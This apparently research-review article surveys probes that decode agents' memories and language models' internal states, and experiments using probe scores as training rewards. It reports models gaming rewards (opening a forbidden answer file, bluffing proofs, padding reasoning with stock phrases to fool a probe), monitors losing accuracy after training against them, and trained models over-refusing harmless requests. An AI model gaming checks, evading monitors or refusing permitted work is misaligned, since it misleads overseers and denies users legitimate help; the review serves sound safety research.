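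A collision is much easier to recover than a floor plan. It shows up in the agent's readings as a forward step with too little movement, and an untrained network might also retain that for a step or two. The 98 percent result is therefore weaker evidence of learning than the map result, unless one knows how an untrained memory scores on the same question and how often collisions happen. A memory of collisions would clearly be useful to an agent without sight or touch, since bumps are its only direct evidence of where the walls are.

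The researchers also trained decoders to work out where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders that received the memory of a different episode. The errors were larger for positions on an excursion. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours, which makes sense for a memory of limited size because the way around a dead end matters more than the steps taken inside it.

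This fits the transplant results, but the measure exaggerates the effect somewhat. The researchers divide each error by the distance between the agent's past and present positions. An excursion brings the agent back close to where it was, so that distance is often small, which makes an ordinary error look large. Loops may also be harder for any decoder to predict, because it can guess a steady walk, but not a loop, from the end point.

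The decoder's predictions beat chance ten steps ahead, but further ahead their relative error was worse than chance, mostly because the decoder failed to predict the agent turning back. These turns are hard to predict from the agent's memory because an agent whose memory indicated a dead end ahead would not enter it.

### From a readable map to a map in use

Together, the isolation, the controls and the new buildings strongly support the claim that blind agents learn to store spatial information. They don't show whether the agent navigates by that information, because the network that takes the shortcuts is the probe, which was trained to do so. The agent's own behaviour does show that it depends on memory of some kind. When the researchers limited its memory to the most recent steps, it performed better the more steps they allowed, up to about a thousand. Because this agent had not been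 trained with a limited memory, they also trained new agents with limited memories from the start. These did better than the original agent did with the same memory length, and also tended to improve with longer memories, up to 256 steps, the most the team had the resources to test. Agents with no memory failed completely, according to Georgia Tech.

These experiments show that the agent needs memory of its past, but not that it needs the map, since it could also need that memory to keep following the same wall. A direct test would be to change the memory so that the decoder draws a wall in a new place, and then check whether the agent walks around it. Wijmans and colleagues say that they have no complete account of how the agent builds its map. They use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as shortcuts, and do not claim to have found the place cells and grid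 cells that neuroscientists associate with cognitive maps in animals.

The setting was also unusually clean. The sensors and movements had no noise, the buildings were mostly homes with regular walls, and each memory lasted only one episode. It is unclear how much of the result would carry over to, say, a drone in a forest.

### Work since 2023

The decoder gave mixed results for agents with depth cameras. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that blindness forced their agents to make maps, because an agent that can see an obstacle has less need to remember it. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a MOLE*, turned this idea into a training method. At points along its route, their sighted main agent passes its memory to a blind helper, which has to reach several nearby targets using only that memory, each target's position and its own past actions. The helper's errors are then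 the training signal for the main agent's memory.

This is the transplant with the isolation deliberately removed, because the aim is to improve the memory rather than measure it. Bono and colleagues explain that the helper has to be blind so that training corrects the memory. If a sighted agent is about to hit a pillar, it can fix the mistake by reacting to the pillar in view, which is easier to learn than remembering it from an earlier look. A blind helper can't see the pillar, so the correction has to pass back into the memory. They also dropped targets that the helper could reach by walking nearly straight, since training on these would add little to the memory about obstacles.

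How the helper received the main agent's memory affected the main agent's success. When the helper started with a copy of the memory, as in the transplant, the trained main agent succeeded in 95.5 percent of simulated episodes without added noise, but only 80.7 percent with it. When the helper instead received the memory as an extra input at every step, the main agent succeeded in 92.8 percent of episodes without noise and 90.9 percent with it. The second method suits real robots better, since their sensors and motors are never exact.

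*GOAT-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents benefit from memory carried over from one task to the next. It gives agents a series of things to find in the same building, and compares their performance with and without erasing the memory after each one. Erasing it reduced SPL from 17.6 to 9.4 percent for a system that builds an explicit record of the scene, but only from 9.4 to 9.0 percent for an agent trained end to end, which is more like the blind agents. The end-to-end agent may have stored little about the building, or stored a lot and failed to use it. A transplant could distinguish these explanations, because a probe trained to read the memory would do well only if the agent had stored a lot.

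More recent systems often store their memory in an explicit form, so a transplant is as simple as copying a file. In the examples shown in *SuperNav-1.5* (2026), agents that inherited a spatial memory from an earlier session took more direct routes from a new starting point than agents that began without one. But in *MemTransfer* (2026), agents succeeded less often when the stored demonstrations came from a nearby starting point or faced the opposite way, and SPL fell proportionally more than success did. The blind agents' memory worked equally well in both directions, probably in part because their readings contain only positions and headings in a fixed frame, while a camera's view of a corridor changes completely when the agent turns around.

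*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* independently varies the mechanism that stores experience and the experience stored as agents move from programming problems to mathematics. The untrained-agent control also separates these two factors.

Probes have also been used to decode maps from language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid to navigate and trained linear and two-layer probes to predict whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On larger grids, the probes located the agent and the goal exactly less often, though their predictions stayed fairly close. Because the model had the whole grid in its prompt, these probes measure how well its activations preserve a map it was given, whereas the blind agents had to build their maps from thousands of steps and collisions.

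## Experiments with the probe's gradient blocked and let through

Wijmans and colleagues blocked the gradient in all their probing experiments, so their results don't show how the agent's memory would have differed without the block. Finding that out requires training networks both with and without it, as Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) did in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. Their agents explore a room, and a decoder answers English questions about it.

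### Questions about a room

The simulated room is L-shaped and contains a new random arrangement of objects in every episode. The objects come in 50 shapes, such as chairs and teddy bears, and 10 colours. The agent sees a small first-person image and earns one point whenever it reaches an object it has not yet visited. Once it has visited them all, it can earn the points again. Each episode lasts 900 steps. The reward never depends on naming an object or remembering its colour.

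The decoder is a recurrent network that starts from a copy of the agent's memory, takes in the question and outputs a one-word answer. It trains at the same time as the agent. Das and colleagues score its answer at the end of the episode, when the object the question is about may have been out of view for a long time.

Three agents received no gradient from the decoder. A plain recurrent agent learned only from the exploration reward. A contrastive agent also learned to pick out its true future view from a set of wrong ones, and a generative agent also learned to predict the pixels of that view. Another agent did receive the decoder's gradient, so wrong answers changed its memory as well as the decoder. As a baseline, the agent's images were blanked, so the decoder had only the question.

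The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with margins of error of about three points. The overall score also covers two kinds of question that compare counts.

| Question | Question only | Plain, blocked | Contrastive, blocked | Generative, blocked | Gradient open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the (colour) object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the (shape)? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
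| Is there a (shape)? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many (shape) are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many (colour) objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| What colour is the (shape) near the (shape)? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| What is the (colour) object near the (shape)? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Overall | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The 96 percent on the shape question shows that the task is learnable: the images contain the answer, the memory can hold it, and the decoder can read it out. Without that result, the plain agent's 4 percent might only mean the question was too hard. But the 96 percent does not show what an agent learns by exploring, because this agent's memory was trained on the answers.

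Only the scores with the probe's gradient blocked show what the agent learned without training from the probe. All the agents that could see earned high rewards and visited every object more than once, so the plain agent had been close to the green chair. Yet its decoder did no better than one given only the question. Exploration alone did not teach the agent to keep a record of shapes that a decoder could read, but adding image prediction did.

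The generative and open-gradient agents have close overall scores, 60 and 63 percent, but these average over yes-or-no questions, which a decoder can often guess, and questions on which the open gradient gave no advantage. The two agents tied on colours and on counting objects of a given colour. On whether an object was present, the open-gradient agent scored 60 percent, below the generative agent's 72 and no better than the question-only baseline. It also trailed on one of the comparisons, by 51 to 56, though that gap is close to the margin of error. Das and colleagues suspect that training for exploration and many kinds of question at once forced trade-offs. They call the open-gradient agent an upper bound, but it isn't one for every question, so the information may still be learnable when such an agent fails.

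Das and colleagues do not specify whether the open-gradient agent also learned to predict images. If it did not, it should be compared with the plain agent, and opening the gradient raised accuracy on shapes from 4 to 96 percent. If it did, the increase was from 72 to 96 percent.

### Could a better decoder have found the answer?

Das and colleagues varied the decoder's depth, meaning the number of computing steps it takes before answering, to check whether a weak decoder explained the low scores. Accuracy with the generative agent rose as depth increased from one step to 12 and declined beyond that, while accuracy with the plain agent stayed at chance at every depth.

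This makes it likely that the plain agent's memory lacked the answer, at least in any form that a decoder of this type could learn to read. The memory still held other information, since the plain agent's decoder beat the question-only baseline by 14 points on counting objects of a given colour. The contrastive agent shows more clearly that a memory can hold information about the room even when a decoder fails on one question. Its decoder answered the shape question at about chance, but a different decoder reconstructed a map of the room better from the contrastive agent's memory than from the plain agent's.

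The decoder could also memorise which shapes tend to go with which colours, so Das and colleagues withheld certain combinations from its training. For example, the training answers might include blue cars and green tables but no blue tables. The decoder still scored well above chance on the withheld combinations when it used the generative agent's memory. The three blocked agents also ranked in the same order in a second simulated environment, with all training settings unchanged.

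### Blocked decoders in earlier work

Both prediction methods came from studies that had already used decoders with blocked gradients. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, trained networks to predict future views from recordings of an agent moving at random, and decoded the agent's position and heading from the networks' memories. In a toy grid world, the decoder's output was spread over many cells at first, then narrowed to three neighbouring cells when the agent saw a wall.

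The most informative experiment used two small rooms, each with two objects in random places. Touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point in one room and did nothing in the other. The decoder located the objects much better in the first room. With the best of the three methods, its loss was 0.086 there and 0.164 in the second room, where the memory lost track of an object as soon as the agent turned away. The networks had learned to remember objects that changed what the agent would see later. If the probe's gradient had been let through, it would have trained the networks to remember the objects in both rooms, which could have hidden this difference.

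Guo and colleagues also found a case where blocking the gradient was not enough. In a room where the objects never moved, every method scored well on their positions. The researchers think the decoder had memorised the positions, because the same methods failed when the objects moved between episodes.

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues introduced the generative method in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) and compared it with the contrastive one in a simulated city of coloured boxes. The contrastive memory gave the best decoding of position but poor maps, while the generative memory gave the best maps. Their explanation is that a network can tell one moment from another by tracking its location, and one city from another by some superficial difference, without forming a map. The same shortcut might explain why the contrastive agent in the question-answering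 study did so badly on shapes.

A decoder that trains alongside an agent has to read the agent's memory while that memory keeps changing. Gregor and colleagues saw their map decoder's error vary widely while the agent was learning. They suggested that the reward's gradient might be disturbing the memory, that the agent's behaviour might be changing, or that the memory's format might be changing faster than the decoder could adapt.

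One remedy is to fit a new probe at each stage. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes doing this for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, with new recordings for each saved version because the agent's behaviour changes too. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), as a language model trained on coding problems, an unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) addresses the first suspected cause with a stop-gradient in the opposite direction, which keeps the reward's gradient out of a memory that learns to predict a teammate's behaviour and location.

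### The same network trained both ways

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner made a cleaner comparison in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022). They trained a recurrent network on 29,000 recorded walks through random mazes to predict what the agent would see next. A probe with four hidden layers used the network's memory and the agent's position to predict which cells of the maze were walls. They blocked the probe's gradient from reaching this network, and let it through in a second network of the same design.

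In mazes of 9 by 9 cells, the probe got 90.0 percent of the cells right when the gradient was blocked and 99.7 percent when it was let through. In mazes of 15 by 15 cells, it got 80.2 and 88.5 percent. Many cells are the same in every maze, so a constant guess already gets 80.8 percent in the small mazes and 78.3 percent in the large ones. The probe's improvement over that guess with the gradient blocked was about half of its improvement with the gradient let through in the small mazes, and less than a fifth in the large ones.

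Letting the gradient through also helps to explain the errors. In the large mazes, even a network trained directly on the walls got 11.5 percent of the cells wrong, so its memory or its training was inadequate. The blocked network got 8.3 percentage points more wrong, either because its training didn't reward storing the information or because it stored the information in a form the probe couldn't read. Better prediction recovers some of this accuracy with the gradient still blocked. The best blocked network in the study reached 94.0 percent accuracy in the small mazes, but only 80.5 percent in the large ones.

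Pasukonis and colleagues considered whether a four-layer probe was computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the network. A linear probe did poorly, and using more than four layers helped little. When the four-layer probe read an untrained network, it barely beat a constant guess.

### Opening the gradient on purpose

Many researchers want the probe's training to change the agent's memory. Pasukonis and colleagues also added a probe for the positions of objects to Dreamer, an agent that learns a predictive model of its surroundings, and let the probe's gradient through to the agent. In these mazes the agent has to find coloured objects in a given order, returning to the same ones many times. In mazes of 11 by 11 cells, the extra training raised the number of objects it found per episode from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as a human player's 44.3. In the largest mazes the number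 rose from 5.6 to 14.7, while the human found 67.7.

The researchers took this as evidence that poor memory had limited the agent's performance. They excluded the improved agent from their benchmark's baselines because its training had used the objects' true positions, which the other agents never received.

An added probe like this is an auxiliary task, and its training signal is an auxiliary loss. The maze agents in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* had two such losses alongside their blocked position decoder. One trained them to predict the distance to surfaces in view, and the other to predict whether they had returned to an earlier spot. In a large maze with a fixed goal, using the agent's memory to predict distance raised the area under the learning curve, a measure that rewards fast learning, from 59.9 to 157.6. The researchers wrote that they "do not necessarily care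 about the specific performance obtained" on an auxiliary prediction, whereas that performance is the result a probe is meant to provide.

Pixel prediction in the question-answering study was also an auxiliary loss, and the blocked decoder measured that loss's side effects. Nobody had trained the generative agent to tell a chair from a teddy bear, so the 72 percent reflects what it learned from predicting images.

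Such a finding doesn't by itself show how well an agent performs. The contrastive and generative agents both explored better than the plain one, yet their probe scores on shapes were 6 and 72 percent respectively. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier probing studies, including that of Das and colleagues, for not showing that probe scores correlate with performance. They trained image networks in several ways without rewards, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict whether a game was giving a reward at that moment. Across nine Atari games, agents built on networks with better probe scores tended to play better. Their probes, however, predicted something much closer to the agent's task than the shape of a green object.

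### Frozen and jointly trained language models

Researchers have recently made similar comparisons in language models, usually to build a detector. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a model had made up. They compared a linear probe on an unchanged model with a probe trained jointly with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights.

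On Llama-3.1-8B, joint training raised the probe's AUC (the chance that it scores a made-up item higher than a genuine one) from 0.854 to 0.894. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9 to 63.4 percent, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 35.9 percent of the time. In a few examples from other jointly trained models, the answers became more cautious. One model gave a wrong name and immediately added that it could not confirm it.

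Obeso and colleagues repaired most of the damage by penalising any change in the probabilities of the model's next words. With a strong penalty, the AUC was still 0.890, MMLU accuracy was 71.2 percent, and the judge preferred the new answers slightly more than half the time. This works well for building a detector but is less useful for studying the original model, because the penalty applies only to the output. Training can still rearrange the internal state while leaving the next words almost unchanged, as in the two-unit memory, where the agent's answers never changed.

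*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It freezes all the model's weights but inserts a few trainable vectors into the input and trains them together with a linear probe. The probe's gradient passes through the frozen model to reach these vectors. However, the vectors change the internal state that the probe reads, so a high score shows what the model can represent when given a specially trained prompt, not what it represents in ordinary use.

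Further training without the probe's gradient has less predictable effects. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), researchers fine-tuned only a small set of a model's parameters and then fitted linear probes. The probes became better at detecting false answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, but worse on those from NQ-Open.

Blocking the gradient is also useful when probes aren't being used for measurement. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) uses probes to steer a text generator and trains them alongside it behind a stop-gradient. This removes the need to balance the probes' losses against the generator's, and it lets several probes train on the same generator at once without changing one another's inputs.

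## Experiments that use a probe's score as a reward

Pasukonis and colleagues let their probe change an agent only through the probe's gradient. A probe can also change an agent if its score is part of the reward, and a stop-gradient does not block this. Since 2025, several groups have deliberately used a probe's score in the reward. Most of them want to train for a quality that takes a lot of work to check in the output, such as whether a long answer is true.

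Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which such a reward can act. Suppose a language model with weights θ writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the reward is a probe's score g(h) on the state h that the model computes for that text. The gradient of the average reward J is then

∇J = E[g(h) ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇g(h)]

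where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y. The first term is the usual reward update, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second changes the state the model computes for a given answer, so that the same words score higher. A stop-gradient removes the second term, but h still comes from the model in training and can shift as its weights change. Researchers can prevent this by computing h with a frozen copy, a second model whose weights never change. The model in training can then raise its reward only by writing different text.

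### Rewarding a model for correcting its errors

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. They used Gemma-3-12B, Google's open-weights model.

The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers, searched the web, and labelled each claim as supported or not. The researchers fitted two probes to the original Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. The second probe's AUC was 0.94 on held-out examples. Both probes weigh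 the activations of many tokens, so they are more complex than a linear probe.

When the second probe flags a claim, the model in training receives that claim in a new prompt. The model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response. For example, if an answer gave the wrong year for a treaty, a retraction would admit the mistake, and a correction would also have to give the right year.

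Two more probes score these responses, one for retractions and one for corrections. Prasad and colleagues fitted them to Gemini's verdicts on earlier responses. During training, the frozen copy of Gemma reads the response, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The copy also marks the response, in words, for legibility and relevance. The reward is the product

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

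so an unreadable response earns little however well the probe rates it. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers added a term that held corrections and retractions near a ratio of 60 to 40. Training ran for 360 steps. Computing the rewards for the first 300 cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every response with web search.

The finished system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. In this system the detection probes keep running while the trained model writes. For each flagged claim, the model drafts 32 responses, and the reward probes help pick the best. The reduction has three parts:

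- 10 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points come from inserting the responses into the answer as the model writes it, after which the rest of the answer contains fewer false claims.
- 13 points come from the responses resolving errors, after subtracting any they introduce.

The trained model alone accounts for only the 10 points. The 35 points require the probes to be running, and training contributed less to them than the headline figure suggests. Hallucinations fell by roughly 31 percent even when the original Gemma wrote the responses at the places the probes flagged. Using the probes as a reward therefore accounts for at most about 27 of the 58 points, and using them as detectors accounts for the rest.

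The detection probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of the ones caught, the system corrected 22 percent, retracted 36 percent and handled 42 percent badly.

### Did the model game the reward?

Gemma's answers contained about as many checkable claims after training as before (an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6), so it did not avoid false claims by making fewer claims. With responses inserted, the average fell to 59.1, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the model becoming more cautious once it has seen its own corrections. They also showed Gemini 1,000 pairs of answers without telling it which model wrote each one. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time, so training had not made the answers noticeably better or worse in style. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by a point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from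 69.2 to 67.2.

The main weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini tends to accept some kind of false claim, the probes would learn to reward such claims, and the final grading would miss them. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also found that answers occasionally broke down after repeated or severe corrections.

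The probes remained usable after training. Prasad and colleagues ran the detection probes, which had played no part in the reward, on the trained model's activations. At a fixed cutoff, 85 percent of the claims the probes flagged were false, and they flagged 56 percent of all the false claims. These figures are not comparable with the earlier AUC of 0.94, so they do not show how much accuracy the probes lost. The researchers tested the reward probes with a direct comparison, picking the best of 32 responses first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's. The proportions of successful corrections and retractions were almost identical, but the test covered only one training run, and the researchers accept that longer training might change the result.

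Since training selected for high probe scores, the evidence that Gemma improved has to come from Gemini's count of false claims.

### One probe as a selector and as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, compared a probe with an exact check. Qwen2.5-0.5B was given puzzles in which it had to combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and a short program checked whether each equation was right. After ordinary reinforcement learning with that check as the reward, a linear probe on the model's state at the end of its reasoning separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98.

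They first used the probe to select answers. The model wrote 16 solutions to each puzzle, and they kept the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

Then they made the probe's score the only reward and trained the model for another 100 steps. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy held steady for the first 30 steps and then fell from 57 to 32 percent. In a second run, starting from the model before any reinforcement learning, the score and accuracy diverged immediately. The proportion of correct first answers fell from 29 to 7 percent.

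The probe was trained on solutions in which correct equations tended to come with orderly reasoning, so it partly measured the style of the reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stock features, such as numbered steps and the phrase "step by step". After the second run, every solution had at least three of them, compared with 15 percent of solutions from the model trained on the exact check. The correlation between these features and correctness had dropped from 0.32 to 0.03. One solution gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, for a target of 25.

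A selector chooses among solutions the model already writes, where style still predicts correctness fairly well. Training on the score produces new solutions in which style is no longer a fair predictor. The AUC of 0.98, though accurate for the old solutions, therefore gave little indication of how well the probe would work on the new ones.

The frozen copy is only one possible explanation for why the experiment with Gemma succeeded and this one failed. Yeung and Ramaswamy also read the probe from a copy, but they reloaded it from the latest version of the model in each round, so the states behind the reward changed during training. However, the model earned its high scores through the text it wrote, and a permanently frozen copy might have rated the same stock phrases just as highly. The two studies also differ in model size, probe type, task, and the marks for legibility and relevance,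 any of which could have mattered.

Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented the collapse. A wrong equation received at most 0.1 from the check, so no probe score could give it a high reward. The resulting model got 61.1 percent of its first answers right, compared with 58.3 percent for a model trained on the check alone, but the difference was not significant when the researchers counted one solution per puzzle. Multiplying the probe's score by Gemma's reward has the same form, but that reward measures legibility and relevance, not whether a claim is true. Multiplying by an exact check is possible only for tasks that have one, and a probe is least needed for those tasks.

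Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the model used the direction that the probe reads. Before the probe was used in the reward, pushing the model's state along that direction affected accuracy no more than pushing it along a random one. After the first run, the probe's direction gave accuracy 8 points higher than a random direction did at one of the three strengths they tried. The evidence is weak because they tested about 100 partial solutions and the random directions alone moved accuracy by several points. If the result holds up, a reward can cause a property that was only decodable before training to affect behaviour.

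### Frozen and refitted probes

After training changes a model, researchers can reuse the old probe to test whether the old way of reading the property still works, or refit it to test whether a probe of that kind can still decode the property. Fel and colleagues extend this into five levels of monitoring, each allowing more to change: reuse the old linear probe, refit it, fit a nonlinear probe, read another layer, or have a different model judge the text. Success at the last level provides no evidence about the trained model's internal state.

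Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in which a file held the target number and the instructions told the model not to open it. The model could also succeed honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in a range it was given. With ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15 percent of attempts to 100 percent within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden file access from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly.

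As a control, they subtracted the score along a random direction, and cheating rose just as it had in ordinary training. The lower rate of cheating therefore came from the information in the probe's direction, not from the extra term in the reward. The effect also carried over to a task the models had not trained on, chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model opened that file in 30 percent of games, and the models trained with a probe opened it in at most 0.4 percent.

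To test the probes afterwards, Fel and colleagues passed the same recorded attempts through each version of the model, so that only the internal states differed, not the text. In a second experiment, they trained two models, Mistral-7B and a Llama-3-8B with its tendency to refuse removed, to give fewer harmful answers. They tested whether the probes could tell harmful answers from safe ones by passing the same 1,000 answers from the BeaverTails dataset through each version of the models. The table compares their results with those in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025). The first two rows give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and the others give AUC.

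| What the model trained on | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file: probe in the reward, gradient let through | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file: probe in the reward, no gradient | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers: gradient through the probe | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Toxic replies: gradient through the probe | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Toxic replies: preferences chosen by a probe | 0.98 | 0.93 |
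| Toxic replies: preferences chosen by a text classifier | 0.87 | 0.77 |

In the first experiment, the probe began at 0.98. Passing the gradient through the probe made it nearly useless, but a new linear probe recovered almost all of the information. Using the score only as a reward degraded the original probe much less.

The harmful-answer experiment helps show how much of that damage the reward itself caused. The frozen probe's AUC was 0.87 after training with no penalty for harm, and 0.84 to 0.86 when the probe's score served as a reward. To isolate the gradient's effect, Fel and colleagues added a gradient through the probe to a training method that already penalised harmful text. This lowered the frozen probe's AUC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. These runs used a single random seed.

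*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports the same contrast. After training with a linear probe's score in the reward, the frozen probe still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses, with few false alarms. After training with the monitor's penalty directly in the loss, the frozen monitors flagged none of those responses, across four types of monitor and three seeds. But the alarm cutoffs also stayed at their original values, so a monitor that raises no alarms may still rank cheating responses above honest ones, with every score now below the cutoff.

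A probe can also stay accurate while the behaviour goes wrong. When a frozen model supplied the reward, Mistral's and Llama's harmfulness scores fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the two models refused 14 to 20 percent of a set of harmless requests. With longer training, they produced moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless. Freezing the scoring model protected the internal state that the probe reads, but did not prevent the kind of gaming through text that Yeung and Ramaswamy saw.

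### When probes drift without being in the reward

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, which fairly often gives toxic replies to toxic comments, in two ways. In one, they added a probe's estimate of toxicity to the training loss and backpropagated through the probe into the model. In the other, they generated five replies to each comment with the original model, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic, and trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic. For comparison, they also picked the replies with a text classifier instead of the probe.

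Preference training with one probe reduced toxic replies from 23 to 14 percent, and training with the classifier reduced them to 11 percent. Probes lost more accuracy after training with the classifier than after training with a probe, even though the classifier does not use the model's internal state (last two rows of the table). Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences favors keeping the features the probe reads. The probe also scored only the original model's states, before training began, so training never rewarded a change in those states. The results come from one seed, and the team measured toxicity on only 100 comments, so the gap between 14 and 11 percent is three replies.

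The classifier run illustrates the general difficulty that an agent's internal state changes during training whether or not anyone uses a probe. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, with no probe in the reward. Their model read a set of facts and rules and had to decide whether a given conclusion followed. It could answer "derivable", ideally with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow. The reward was b for an unproved claim of "derivable" and a larger amount, r, for an "underivable" answer whose list passed a check.

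On a case where the conclusion doesn't follow, the false answer earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. Bluffing therefore pays more on average when

p·r < b

The starting model produced valid lists 77 percent of the time, so bluffing earned more reward unless r was at least 1.3 times b. In runs where r was well below that threshold, the model ended up answering "derivable" to almost everything.

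Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe that distinguished derivable from underivable cases with 99 percent accuracy. They kept it frozen and applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff. With its original cutoff of zero, the probe classified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable cases as derivable. This error rate alone does not show that the models had lost the distinction.

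The probe still separated derivable from underivable cases, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The average score for underivable cases had risen above the old cutoff, to between 2 and 13, but the average for derivable cases was between 22 and 27. A new cutoff of about 17 would have fallen between the two averages in every run. In the models that stayed honest, the probe remained 91 to 99.6 percent accurate with its old cutoff.

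Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represented the truth. Their result shows that the truth could be decoded along a direction fixed in advance, which is stronger evidence than a good score from a refitted probe. But the scores of underivable cases moved towards the answer the models now gave. This suggests that the direction also carries some information about the answer a model is about to give, so the probe may never have measured the truth alone.

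Given these results, experiments that put a probe in the reward also need a control run with the same training but without the probe. A fall in a frozen probe's score is evidence against the reward only if it is larger than the fall in the control run. Researchers should also report the AUC alongside accuracy at the old cutoff, because a shift in all the scores can sharply reduce that accuracy while barely changing the AUC.

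### The dispute of February 2026

Goodfire published its work on Gemma in February 2026 as part of a larger plan, set out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, to use interpretability tools to guide training. AI safety researchers objected to the plan. Some of them call training against one's own interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a name Wehner and Fritz trace to a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz.

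The critics want to keep some evidence about a model out of its training. Developers who train on a model's answers can still look for problems in its written reasoning or its internal state. If they train on the internal state as well, they have nothing left to check. A model trained against an internal detector may learn to evade it, and the developers would then see fewer alarms without knowing whether the behaviour had stopped. The critics therefore want to use probes only for testing. They also distrust the incentives. They expect companies to adopt a method that seems to fix a costly flaw unless someone has already proved that it does harm, and Goodfire could profit from selling it.

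Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the technique fail, especially when the gradient passes through the probe. It cites the work on Gemma as evidence that a frozen copy can withstand long training. It also takes seriously the idea of using interpretability as a test, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed. It proposes using fast tools such as probes to guide training, and separate, slower and more thorough tools to test the finished model. Goodfire concedes that the two sets of tools may share assumptions, so one failure could affect both, and that all such solutions are "currently hypothetical".

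Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also defended the research, though not its immediate use in the most advanced models. He argued that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal signals are more fragile than other proxies. He doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect. He worried more about repeatedly refitting a probe during training than about using a fixed one, because refitting puts pressure on whether the model's internal state can be read at all.

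In Fel and colleagues' later experiments on Mistral and Llama, with the gradient let through, the original probe failed within 50 updates whether they kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. A new linear probe recovered most of the information in both cases. This is mildly reassuring about refitting, but companies train their models for far longer.

The two sides also disagree about how soon the question will matter. Nanda expected that reading internal states during training would be too awkward to use on the largest models for now, while others thought an engineer could add a probe to the reward in days. Companies have long trained chatbots with reward models, many of which are language models with a linear layer on their final activations. Such a reward model is close to a probe on a separate network, and its use has not obviously made the chatbots' own states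 harder to read.

So far, the experiments support Goodfire on a narrow point. If no gradient passes through the probe, its score can serve as a reward for a few hundred steps and the probe will often still work. The experiments do not answer the critics' case for a held-out test, because in all of them the researchers could check the probe against something outside the model, such as web searches, an equation checker or a record of opened files. Developers looking for a hidden goal would have no such outside check, so they could not tell whether a probe that had served as a reward could still detect the goal.

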